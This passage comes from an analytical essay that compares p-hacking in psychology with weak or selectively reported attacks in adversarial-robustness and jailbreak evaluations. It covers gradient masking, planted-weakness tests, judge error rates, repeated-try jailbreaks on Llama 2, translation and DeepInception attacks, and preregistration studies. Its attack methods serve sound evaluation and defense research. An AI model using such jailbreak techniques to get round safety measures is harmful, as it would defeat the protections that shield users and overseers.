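An author who leaves out a damaging attack misleads readers by selecting results, as does a psychologist who leaves out an unhelpful analysis. But p-hacking presents chance variation as a real effect, whereas a weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Psychologists can correct a result for the number of tests they ran. A robustness evaluation needs no such correction for the number of attacks, but if an attack was weak, the defense should be tested with a stronger one.

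### Worst cases and averages

A psychology experiment usually tests a claim about an average, such as whether one song puts people in a better mood than another, so one listener whose mood gets worse doesn't refute it. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defense is effective only if no attack can bypass it. If a model mislabels one allowed version of an image, it is not robust on that image, even if it labels every other version correctly.

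Random testing measures averages well but rarely finds uncommon failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately might still find one.

The contrast with psychology is only partial, because robust accuracy is also an average. So is the adversarial risk that Uesato and colleagues defined, which Carlini and colleagues write as E[max L(f(x′), y)]. The maximum covers every allowed version x′ of one image, and the average, E, covers all images. The comparison with p-hacking mostly fails for an author's choice of attack, which affects the search for the maximum, but mostly holds for the choice of test images, which affects the average.

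### Extra tests and extra attacks

*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* gives the example of a researcher who compares the activity of twenty genes in patients and a control group. If none of the genes really differs between the groups and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each gene would need p < 0.0025. This brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. But the correction also lowers power, as *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* points out, so the researcher will miss more genes that really differ.

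Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that a correction for multiple testing is necessary only when a claim would follow from "at least one" significant result. His example is a researcher who tests for gender differences in attitudes toward biology, chemistry and physics. If any one significant result is enough to claim a difference in attitudes toward science, the false-positive rate for that claim is 14.3%. If the researcher makes a separate claim about each subject, the rate for each claim is 5%.

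A robustness claim requires the model to withstand every attack. Some drug trials similarly require a drug to improve every one of several outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that this makes a false claim of effectiveness less likely than relying on any single outcome. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing each of two independent tests, its chance of passing both is 0.25%. The FDA adds that a drug that works may also be more likely to fail such a trial. In contrast, extra attacks cannot make a robust model fail if the scoring is correct, as a short proof shows.

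Let Sₖ be the set of test images that the model still classifies correctly after k attacks. With n test images, measured robust accuracy is |Sₖ|/n.

1. Another attack can remove images from this set but cannot add any, so |Sₖ₊₁|/n ≤ |Sₖ|/n.
2. No attack can remove an image on which the model is truly robust, so |Sₖ|/n never falls below the true robust accuracy on those images.

For example, suppose an author adds a third attack, C, to the earlier example of two attacks on ten images.

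| Attack | Inputs it breaks | Robust accuracy under this attack alone | Robust accuracy under all attacks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 70% | 50% |
| C | 6 | 90% | 40% |

The worst-case score is 40%, because only inputs 7 to 10 survive all three attacks. A fourth attack that broke only inputs 2 and 5 would leave the score unchanged. C breaks the fewest inputs, but it finds a failure that A and B both miss.

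If the author published only C's result, the paper would report 90%. This selection resembles p-hacking, since the author treats surviving at least one attack as enough to claim robustness. But correcting for the number of attacks would make no sense, because it would discount some of the six broken inputs just because three attacks had searched for them, even though the model demonstrably gets all six wrong. The fault is omitting A and B, which the author can fix by reporting them and adding attacks that might find different failures.

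### Bias that a larger test cannot remove

In the earlier example of an author who builds twenty versions of a defense, masked gradients raise the measured robust accuracy to 70% when the true value is 40%. The 95% confidence interval around 70% is 67.2% to 72.8% with 1,000 test images, 69.1% to 70.9% with 10,000, and 69.9% to 70.1% with a million. Adding test images narrows the interval around the wrong value, and none of these intervals contains 40%.

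Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as the difference between validity and reliability. A confidence interval measures reliability, meaning how much a result might vary from sample to sample, but it can't show whether the test measures the right thing.

Larger samples limit how big a false effect can look, although a simulation by Stefan and Schönbrodt showed that they don't prevent p-hacking. With 20 people in each group, a difference must be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to reach p < 0.05. With 2,000 in each group, 0.06 is enough, so a false positive will usually be small. A weak attack, by contrast, can overstate robustness by 30 percentage points no matter how many images are tested.

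Replication also works differently. If a psychologist has p-hacked an effect that doesn't exist, a second team that repeats the experiment with one fixed analysis has only a 5% chance of a significant result. But repeating a weak attack on new images reproduces the inflated score. Bell and Kampman distinguish between checking a result, with methods as close as possible to the original, and checking a conclusion, with independent methods. Rerunning a defense paper's code can confirm its 70% score, but only a different attack can show that the model isn't robust.

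### No error rate to protect

The 5% false-positive rate in psychology comes from a null distribution, which describes how results would vary from sample to sample if there were no effect. P-hacking is harmful because it raises the real error rate above the stated 5%. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that the null hypothesis for a defense should be that it is not robust. This sensibly places the burden of proof on those claiming robustness, but it doesn't provide a null distribution from which to calculate a p-value.

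To calculate an error rate for a robustness evaluation, an author would need the probability that the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist. That probability depends on why the model isn't robust. PGD may break one model in a single step and fail every time against another that masks its gradients. Neither model is robust, so the null hypothesis that a model isn't robust doesn't determine how often the attack should fail. So the evaluation has no stated 5% error rate that omitting an attack could raise to 64%.

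An author can calculate a p-value for a narrower claim. Suppose PGD fails from 300 independent random starting points around one image. If PGD succeeded from at least 1% of possible starting points, the probability of 300 failures would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the author can reject that hypothesis at the 5% level. But the test doesn't rule out adversarial examples that PGD can't reach from any starting point.

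A failed attack is more like a nonsignificant result than a significant one. Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, introduced the term "reverse P-hacking" for steering a test toward nonsignificance. They studied experiments that randomly assign subjects to groups, where researchers may check that the groups don't already differ in ways that could affect the outcome. By chance, 5% of these checks should be significant, but a significant one makes the experiment look flawed. Researchers can avoid reporting a significant check by adjusting the test or leaving it out.

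Reverse p-hacking is a closer parallel to choosing a weak attack, because the researcher benefits in both cases when a test finds nothing. Using few subjects makes a real difference harder to detect, just as using few attack steps makes an adversarial example harder to find. But psychologists can calculate a test's power, the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. With 20 people in each group, a standard test has about a 34% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Researchers have no general formula for the chance that 20 steps of PGD will find an adversarial example in a new kind of model.

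Rubin points out that error rates in psychology have a similar limit, since they account for random sampling error but not for mistakes in theory, method or analysis. If everyone in an experiment heard one song in the morning and the other at night, the conclusion about the songs could be wrong even if the p-value was correct. A weak attack is more like this badly designed experiment than like p-hacking.

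### A weak attack that the author fully discloses

A fixed plan can prevent p-hacking even if the chosen analysis isn't the best one. *Flexibility in reaction time analysis* simulated 24 ways of preparing reaction times for a test, such as using the mean or the median, transforming the data and removing extreme values. The false-positive rate was 5% when the simulated researcher used only one method and rose as the researcher tried more.

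Fixing the attack in advance doesn't have the same benefit as preregistering a statistical test. Suppose one author publicly commits to ten steps of PGD, runs the attack once and reports every setting. Another tries several attacks and reports only ten-step PGD because it lowered accuracy the least. If their models are the same, both will report the same accuracy, say 70%. The first author's report is honest and correct about ten steps of PGD, but it still doesn't support a claim of 70% accuracy under all changes within epsilon.

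Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding a mistake, without showing that the theorem is false. They argue that critics should likewise be able to reject a defense's evaluation by showing that the attack was too weak. Critics now usually have to produce adversarial examples. A defense whose evaluation failed the proposed standard might still be robust, but its paper would give readers no reason to believe so.

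Disclosure and a fixed plan can largely remove p-hacking, although a fully disclosed psychology experiment with five participants still proves very little. If Simmons and colleagues had disclosed the third song, the other questions and the repeated checks in their Beatles experiment, few readers would have believed the result. Disclosure also helps readers of defense papers, because someone who sees that the author used only ten attack steps knows to try a thousand, but nobody knows the defense's true robustness until someone runs that test.

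### Where chance matters again

The proof that extra attacks can't raise robust accuracy assumes that the test images stay the same and the scoring is correct. If an author can choose the images after seeing the results, the comparison with p-hacking holds. In the ten-input example, testing only inputs 6 to 10 would give a worst-case score of 80%, even with all three attacks.

Reporting the best of several random samples, as in the earlier example with five, is the same kind of selection. If a model's accuracy under an attack is 50%, the best of twenty samples will average about 59% if each has 100 images and about 51% if each has 10,000. Larger samples shrink the advantage from selection because it comes from chance, and testing on one new sample would remove it.

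An author could also run the same attack with twenty random seeds and report only the run that broke the fewest images. But the same twenty runs make a legitimate, stronger attack if the author instead reports their combined result, counting an image as broken if any run broke it.

When scoring is noisy, extra attacks can make a defense look worse than it is. This matters most for language models, because the automated judges that score their replies make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly reports success on 2% of harmless replies, and an attacker makes 100 independent tries at a request that the model never answers harmfully. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that a 1% error rate gives a 39.5% chance of at least one false success in 50 tries.

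This is the same calculation as for the twenty genes, and here correcting for the number of tries does make sense. For the chance of a false success in 100 tries to stay at 5%, the judge could wrongly flag only about one harmless reply in 2,000. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) therefore reports each judge's false-positive rate and overall accuracy.

The 87% figure holds only if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge always misreads replies to 2% of requests and never misreads replies to the others, the false-success rate stays at 2% after any number of tries. Real judges probably fall between these extremes, since they misread some kinds of reply more often than others.

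*The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends reducing these errors by running the judge several times on each reply and counting a success only if every verdict is "harmful". If each verdict on a harmless reply has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, three verdicts are all wrong only 8 times in a million. This reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the judge consistently mislabels a reply. Requiring unanimous verdicts also misses more real successes. If errors are independent, a judge that flags 90% of harmful replies would flag only 73% of them three times in a row.

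*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request rather than stopping at the first. If half of all flagged replies are truly harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five flagged replies is harmful.

Repeated tries also uncover real failures, so ignoring them altogether would be a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none succeeded under any of three scoring methods. With 100 replies per request, all 50 succeeded under a keyword check, which counted any reply that lacked a standard refusal phrase. A stricter judge, itself a language model, rated 50% as successful, and one of the researchers, reading informally, estimated about 42%. The keyword check had apparently counted many false successes, but the model also seems to have answered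 a substantial share of the requests it had refused on the first try.

### The freedom of attack authors

Researchers who propose a new attack want a high success rate, so they can benefit from the same choices, made to raise the rate instead of lowering it. The choice of judge can greatly affect the result. One attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, its success rate was 96.0% according to the keyword check, the highest of eight attacks, and 2.7% according to the stricter judge, the lowest. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

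Attack authors can also choose settings that favor their method. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with DeepInception, which hides the request in a layered science fiction story. When rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception had one reply, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. With one rewriting search and five DeepInception replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The exact figures are uncertain because they used only 50 requests and did not repeat the experiment, but an author promoting either method could have chosen a setup in which it won.

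Even a named measure can have more than one definition to choose from. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some authors use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attacks works, while others use it for the success rate of the best single attack. In the ten-input example, the first definition gives 60% and the second gives 30%.

Picking the best single attack can also introduce chance error. Suppose an author tests twenty jailbreak templates on 50 requests, each template has a true success rate of 30%, and their results are independent. The best one will score about 42% on average, but it would average 30% on new requests. If the author instead counts the requests on which any template worked, and checks each success, the result accurately describes what someone with all twenty templates could do on those requests.

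Whether an attack paper needs a statistical correction depends on its claim. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use attacks as an "existence proof" that a harmful behavior is possible. One verified example is enough for this, however many attempts came before it. A claim that one attack works better than another is about averages, like most claims in psychology. If an author compares two equally good attacks on twenty models, using an independent test at the 5% level for each model, there is a 64% chance of at least one significant difference.

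Verification matters because, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns, even attacks designed for a particular defense can contain bugs. For example, a bug that let pixels change by more than epsilon would make an attack look stronger than it was. If the authors publish their adversarial images, readers can catch such a bug by measuring the changes and running the model themselves.

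Finally, attack authors can leave out the defenses they failed to break, although Tramèr and colleagues did not. With such omissions, every reported break would still be real, but readers would overestimate how often published defenses fail.

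## How can authors show that their attack was strong enough?

A failed attack is evidence for a defense only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak one. Call a defense breakable if its true robust accuracy is far below the figure its authors measured, and sound if it is not. Suppose an attack exposes a breakable defense with probability q and never seems to break a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the attack's failure multiplies the odds that the defense is breakable by

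P(failure | breakable) / P(failure | sound) = (1 − q) / 1 = 1 − q.

Take a reader who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a new defense is breakable, which is a 90% chance.

| Chance that the attack exposes a breakable defense (q) | Odds after it fails | Chance that the defense is breakable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 7.2 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.45 to 1 | 31% |
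| 0.99 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |

A failed attack barely changes the reader's mind if the attack was weak (q = 0.2), but changes it a great deal if it was strong (q = 0.95). Even then, the reader is left with almost a one-in-three chance that the defense can be broken, because they began so doubtful. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody knows the right starting odds and authors almost never estimate q.

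A second failed attack adds evidence only if it might succeed where the first did not. If two attacks with q = 0.5 and unrelated weaknesses both fail, the odds drop to 2.25 to 1. If the second is nearly a copy of the first, it fails whenever the first does, and the odds stay at 4.5 to 1.

### Attacks that also succeed against safe models

An attack with a bug can seem to break a sound defense. In the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, the attack could change pixels by up to ten times as much as the defense allowed, because the code measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. One of the defense's developers found the bug.

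Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more general formula that allows for success against safe models. It concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a language model. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptably safe one. If n independent trials all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

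[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The earlier calculation is the case where q₀ = 0 and n = 1. The table applies the formula to starting odds of 9 to 1, mostly with rates that Kaur chose for illustration.

| Procedure, with no harmful output found | q₁ | q₀ | Multiplier | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.77 | 6.9 to 1 |
| One campaign by a skilled tester | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 to 1 |
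| Five campaigns by a less discriminating tester | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Any number of campaigns | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |

In the last row, the procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, so its failure gives no evidence about whether a model is safe. This could happen if an unreliable judge kept flagging harmless replies. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe models would be 90% in each of the last three rows, so it could not distinguish them.

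The formula assumes independent trials. A tester who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, and Kaur warns that people are most likely to misuse the formula by counting this as a hundred. Fixed prompts are often not independent either, because many come from the same template. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 and replies within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides 520 by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, so the prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. If gradient masking caused all of PGD's failures on 10,000 test images, those failures count as little more than one trial.

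To estimate q₁, a tester needs a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Estimating q₀ is even harder because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe.

### Planting a weakness

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended trying any new attack on models built to be insecure. Zimmermann and colleagues developed this idea into a test that runs on each test image and keeps most of the defense intact.

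1. Keep the whole trained network except its last layer, so that anything in the earlier layers that obstructs attacks is still there.
2. Make 999 random copies of the image with changes smaller than epsilon, and one copy at a corner of the allowed range, where each pixel value has moved by the full epsilon.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the 999 copies in one class and the corner copy in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
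4. The corner copy is now an adversarial example, since it lies within epsilon of the original and has a different class. Run the defense authors' own attack on the new classifier and record whether it finds this example or any other image in the second class.
5. Give a random search a similar number of tries. If it succeeds about as often as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find.

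The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and required a score of at least 0.95. Step 3 guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so every failure means that the attack missed it.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses with weak evaluations, and it flagged eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven. The other two were broken only after the test flagged them. One of the two was a training method with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, whose original attack scored 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics keep updating during the attack, which changed the model being attacked. When Zimmermann's team froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and robust accuracy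 fell to 1% or less.

The other newly broken defense uses a detector to reject suspicious images. An attack on it has to fool both the classifier and the detector, so Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test. In the first, they plant an adversarial example that the detector accepts. However, the detector may reject almost nothing in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The second version therefore requires the attack to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. The original attack, which ignored the detector, scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

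The test has since helped with a defense outside the original thirteen. Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines predictions from several layers of a network, which sees noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Its original evaluation passed only 60% of the planted tests. The re-evaluation then measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, and lowered it in stages on 100 images:

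- PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%.
- Attacking a copy that averaged the layers' predictions, instead of combining them with the defense's own rule, left 32.6%.
- Averaging each gradient over several random draws left 27.5%.
- More steps, more draws and a different loss left 11.3%.

The defense's developers had also pointed to another sign of robustness: unbounded attacks produced images that resembled the target class. Robust models often have this property, but this model had it despite having little robustness.

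### Doubling the steps and removing the limit

Building a new classifier for every test image takes work. Carlini and colleagues also list checks that need only a few extra runs of the same attack:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack succeeds more often, it had not finished searching.
- Remove the limit on epsilon. The attack should now succeed on every image, since it could turn the picture into one of a different class.
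- Raise epsilon gradually. The success rate should never fall, because every smaller change is still allowed.
- Try weaker attacks, such as a single gradient step or thousands of random changes. They should not find adversarial examples that the main attack misses.
- If the defense is random, fix its random choices. An attack that still fails is probably not working correctly.

These checks catch different mistakes. If a model's gradient is exactly zero, PGD never moves, so it gives the same result after 40 steps as after 20 and passes the first check. It fails the second because it cannot reach another class however far it is allowed to move. The first check works better when a model's gradients are usable but PGD needs many steps to find adversarial examples. For example, raising the steps from 20 to 100 was enough to reveal the weakness of the released model that used adversarial logit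 pairing.

Carlini and colleagues call their full checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation. They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and they note that one of the strongest defenses, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, does not satisfy them all.

### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) turns several of these ideas into automatic measurements. Each indicator detects one way a gradient-based attack can fail and points to a remedy.

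| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Substitute a usable gradient |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the model gets right | Keep the best image found |
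| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on epsilon | Change the loss |

An author checks for the first two problems on a small sample before running the full attack, because either one would make the run useless. Checks for the next three come after the run. If the attack still fails and none of these problems has turned up, the author removes the limit on epsilon.

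Silent success affected the PGD code in all four of the most used Python libraries for attacks, so an author could have followed standard practice and still discarded successful attacks. Because implementations differ, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also proposes choosing one with AttackBench, which ranks them by a measure called optimality. A highly ranked implementation is a good one to start with, but a new defense may still obstruct it.

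Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defenses on 100 images each, and all seven evaluations triggered at least one indicator. Applying the remedies lowered the defenses' robust accuracy from a range of 32% to 95% to a range of 0% to 9%. Two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, triggered no indicators.

The indicators also detected problems with attacks that adjust their own step size. Against one detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, such an attack left 3% robust accuracy with the usual loss but 68% with the loss that AutoAttack added for very confident models. With the second loss, the attack failed on seven of ten images even with no limit on perturbation size. That failure would have shown an author who ran only this version that the 68% was unreliable.

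The results for six other models, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard, are harder to interpret. All six triggered the last indicator, five of them on two to five of the ten images checked, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that the models' evaluations were unreliable. But they did not go on to find stronger attacks. An attack that gets stuck on some images even with no limit on the perturbation size has a flaw, though the flaw doesn't show how much a stronger attack would lower robust accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255.

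### Planted training examples

Authors can also plant a weakness in the training data. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, which they call canaries, a term from privacy research. They chose images that an earlier model could easily confuse, and used the class that model ranked second as the wrong label. They then trained a network with the defense as usual and kept the canaries that it had learned to mislabel. Finally, they ran 20 steps of PGD to see whether a change within 8/255 would restore the original label.

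| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.3% | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART, which emphasizes images the network gets wrong | 52.7% | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 49.8% | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The three methods perform similarly on ordinary images but differ widely on canaries. Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluations miss a defense's weakest points. The gap between the last two columns probably exaggerates how much they miss, because a canary has a false label. The attack therefore pushes the network back toward what the picture shows, which should be easier than pushing it toward a mistake. The result also depends on how many canaries the auditor plants. For standard adversarial training, the share restored was 91.1% with 1% canaries, 75.6% with 2% and 86.5% with 5%.

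This audit does not measure the strength of the attack, which Jung and Szyller deliberately held fixed. When PGD fails to restore a canary, nobody knows whether a successful change exists. TRADES may have done better because it resists changes more strongly or because PGD works less well against it. Zimmermann and colleagues' test avoids this ambiguity by making sure that a successful change exists.

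### Weak attacks that pass

Popovic and colleagues show that a defense can pass a list of checks for gradient masking and still mask gradients. They examined Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. Its developers had found none of the five symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, one of which is an attack that fails even with no limit on epsilon. On 100 ImageNet classes at an epsilon of 4/255, the noise seemed to raise robust accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise, which showed that the whole apparent improvement had come from masking.

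Tests that use planted weaknesses can miss problems too. Two weak evaluations passed the test of Zimmermann and colleagues. In one, the attack code worked, but the authors had mistakenly used it to move each image away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one. As a result, the attack corrected the model's mistakes on some images. The test could not reveal this error because the planted classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other evaluation, random search found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

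Authors also choose how hard to make the test, which gives them a new degree of freedom. Moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted example makes the test harder, because it leaves fewer adversarial images to find. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the difficulty for three attacks on one defense, which had 32.3%, 8.2% and 0.7% robust accuracy against them. As the test got harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest kept a perfect score. They advise authors to start with the hardest version and make it easier until their attack nearly always succeeds, then check that it does much better than random search. An author who follows this advice adjusts the test until the attack passes, so the comparison with random search is the only remaining safeguard. Reporting the score at every level of difficulty would let readers see how much the author had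 to ease the test.

An attack can also fail the test and still work. Four of the thirteen improved attacks that broke these defenses scored below 0.95. The other nine passed, compared with two of the originals, so a pass was 4.5 times as common among attacks known to work. This is useful but modest evidence from thirteen hand-picked cases.

An author also can't use the test score as q in the odds calculation. A score of 0.95 means that the attack found a planted example on 95% of images in one altered model, while q is the chance that the attack would expose a defense with a weakness nobody planted. That weakness may be in the last layer, which the test replaces. An author could roughly estimate q by running the same attack, with the same amount of tuning, on many similar defenses that others have already broken, and reporting how many it breaks. The less a new defense resembles those older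 ones, the less the estimate would apply to it.

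## What has preregistration achieved in psychology and in machine learning?

An author who loosens a test of attack strength until the attack passes is choosing the test after seeing its results. Psychologists mainly use preregistration to prevent this kind of choice, and they have used it long enough to compare preregistered studies with ordinary ones. Machine learning researchers have proposed preregistration several times but have tried it only on a small scale.

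### How preregistration and registered reports work

To preregister a study, researchers enter their plan on a website that time-stamps it, such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes the AsPredicted form, on which researchers state whether any data exist yet, then give their hypothesis, main outcome, experimental conditions, exact analyses, rules for excluding observations and sample size. On this form, Simmons and colleagues would have had to name all three songs in their Beatles experiment, fix the number of participants and decide in advance whether to adjust for the father's age. Researchers may still depart from their plan if they disclose and explain the change.

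A fixed plan limits p-hacking and keeps researchers from presenting a hypothesis they found in the data as one they held all along. It does little about publication bias, because researchers may never submit a study that finds no effect, and a journal can still reject it if they do. Registered reports also address publication bias. Reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect data, and may ask for changes. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, write that in 2013 *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to accept registered reports, though a parapsychology journal had run an early version from 1976 to 1992.

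### Do preregistered studies find fewer positive results?

If preregistration prevents false positives, preregistered studies should support their hypotheses less often than ordinary ones. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary psychology papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

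Some of that gap could exist even if everyone reported honestly. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and w the studies' average power. At the 5% threshold, the expected share of positive results is

πw + 0.05(1 − π).

With 80% power, the share of positive results is 72.5% if 90% of hypotheses are true and 44% if 52% are. Researchers who use registered reports may well test less likely hypotheses. Many early registered reports were replications, including the 15 articles in a special journal issue that Nosek and Lakens (2014) introduced in *Registered Reports*, and people may prefer to replicate findings they doubt. But the formula can't give 96% unless power is at least 96%, and Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, notes that power in psychology is notoriously low. Some of the positive results in ordinary papers must therefore come from selective reporting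 or from generous scoring (Scheel and colleagues counted partial support as positive).

By contrast, *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023), which did not include registered reports, found nearly the same share of positive results in preregistered studies (69%) as in others (68%). It matched each of 193 preregistered studies that had earned a prize or a journal's badge with an ordinary study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The 99% confidence interval is wide and allows a preregistered share from roughly 55% to 79%. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (an average correlation of 0.29, against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant.

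The scoring may also have hidden a difference. For preregistered studies, van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. For ordinary studies, they counted nearly every result not labeled as a check or as exploratory, including minor results, which probably come out positive less often than the main one. They did find clear differences in planning. 55% of the preregistered studies included a power analysis, compared with 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 people instead of 116.

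Wiseman and Watt studied a stricter registry in parapsychology, the field that tests for supposed psychic abilities. Its managers review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. Once a plan is accepted, nobody can hide it. The preregistered experiments supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, while ordinary experiments in the same journals supported 95 of 204.

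The table adds two earlier comparisons, one by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* and one by Toth and colleagues, whose figures van den Akker and colleagues report.

| Comparison | Kind of preregistration | Positive results, preregistered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
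| Toth and colleagues | Registered reports and plain registration | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Registered reports and plain registration | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Plain registration | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Registry with reviewed plans | 16% | 47% |

The gap is large in the two comparisons where someone reviewed every plan, and absent in the one where nobody had to review the plans. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registration works only with substantial scrutiny and transparency. That is plausible, but the five comparisons also differ in their fields, hypotheses and scoring, and none of them assigned studies to preregistration at random. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that researchers who choose to preregister may already be more conscientious, and might have reported their results honestly anyway.

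Weak enforcement could also explain why plain registration seems to do so little. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Only two studies followed the plan completely. One disclosed every deviation, and nine disclosed none. A reader who saw the journal's badge but didn't open the plan would have missed the undisclosed deviations.

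The level of detail in an analysis plan also seems to matter. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz cites an analysis of economics field experiments in which Brodeur and colleagues concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan can reduce p-hacking.

### Weak theories and competing teams

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that it may make research more transparent but does not by itself improve scientific reasoning or theory. In Gelman and Loken's example of the mathematics test, a researcher could preregister a test for a difference only among men, run it once and get a valid p-value. The result would be weak support for the theory, because a difference only among women would have fit it just as well. The critics are right about this, but a valid p-value is still useful, because without it the researcher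 wouldn't know whether there was a difference to explain.

Maziarz argues that preregistration could work perfectly in every study and still leave a field with contradictory findings. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small design decisions. Teams therefore have a reason to preregister designs they expect to give a different answer, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking." For example, researchers who test a drug against a sugar pill may report a larger benefit than those who use a placebo that imitates the drug's side effects, even if both teams follow their plans exactly.

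Pre-hacking would not inflate the false-positive rate of any single study, and contradictory results can be useful if they show which details of a design matter. Pre-hacking does harm when readers treat each result as an answer to the same general question. Maziarz shows that the incentive exists, and cites evidence that early replications in pharmacology contradict the original result more often than chance would predict. We do not know how often teams choose a design for this reason.

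### The NeurIPS workshops

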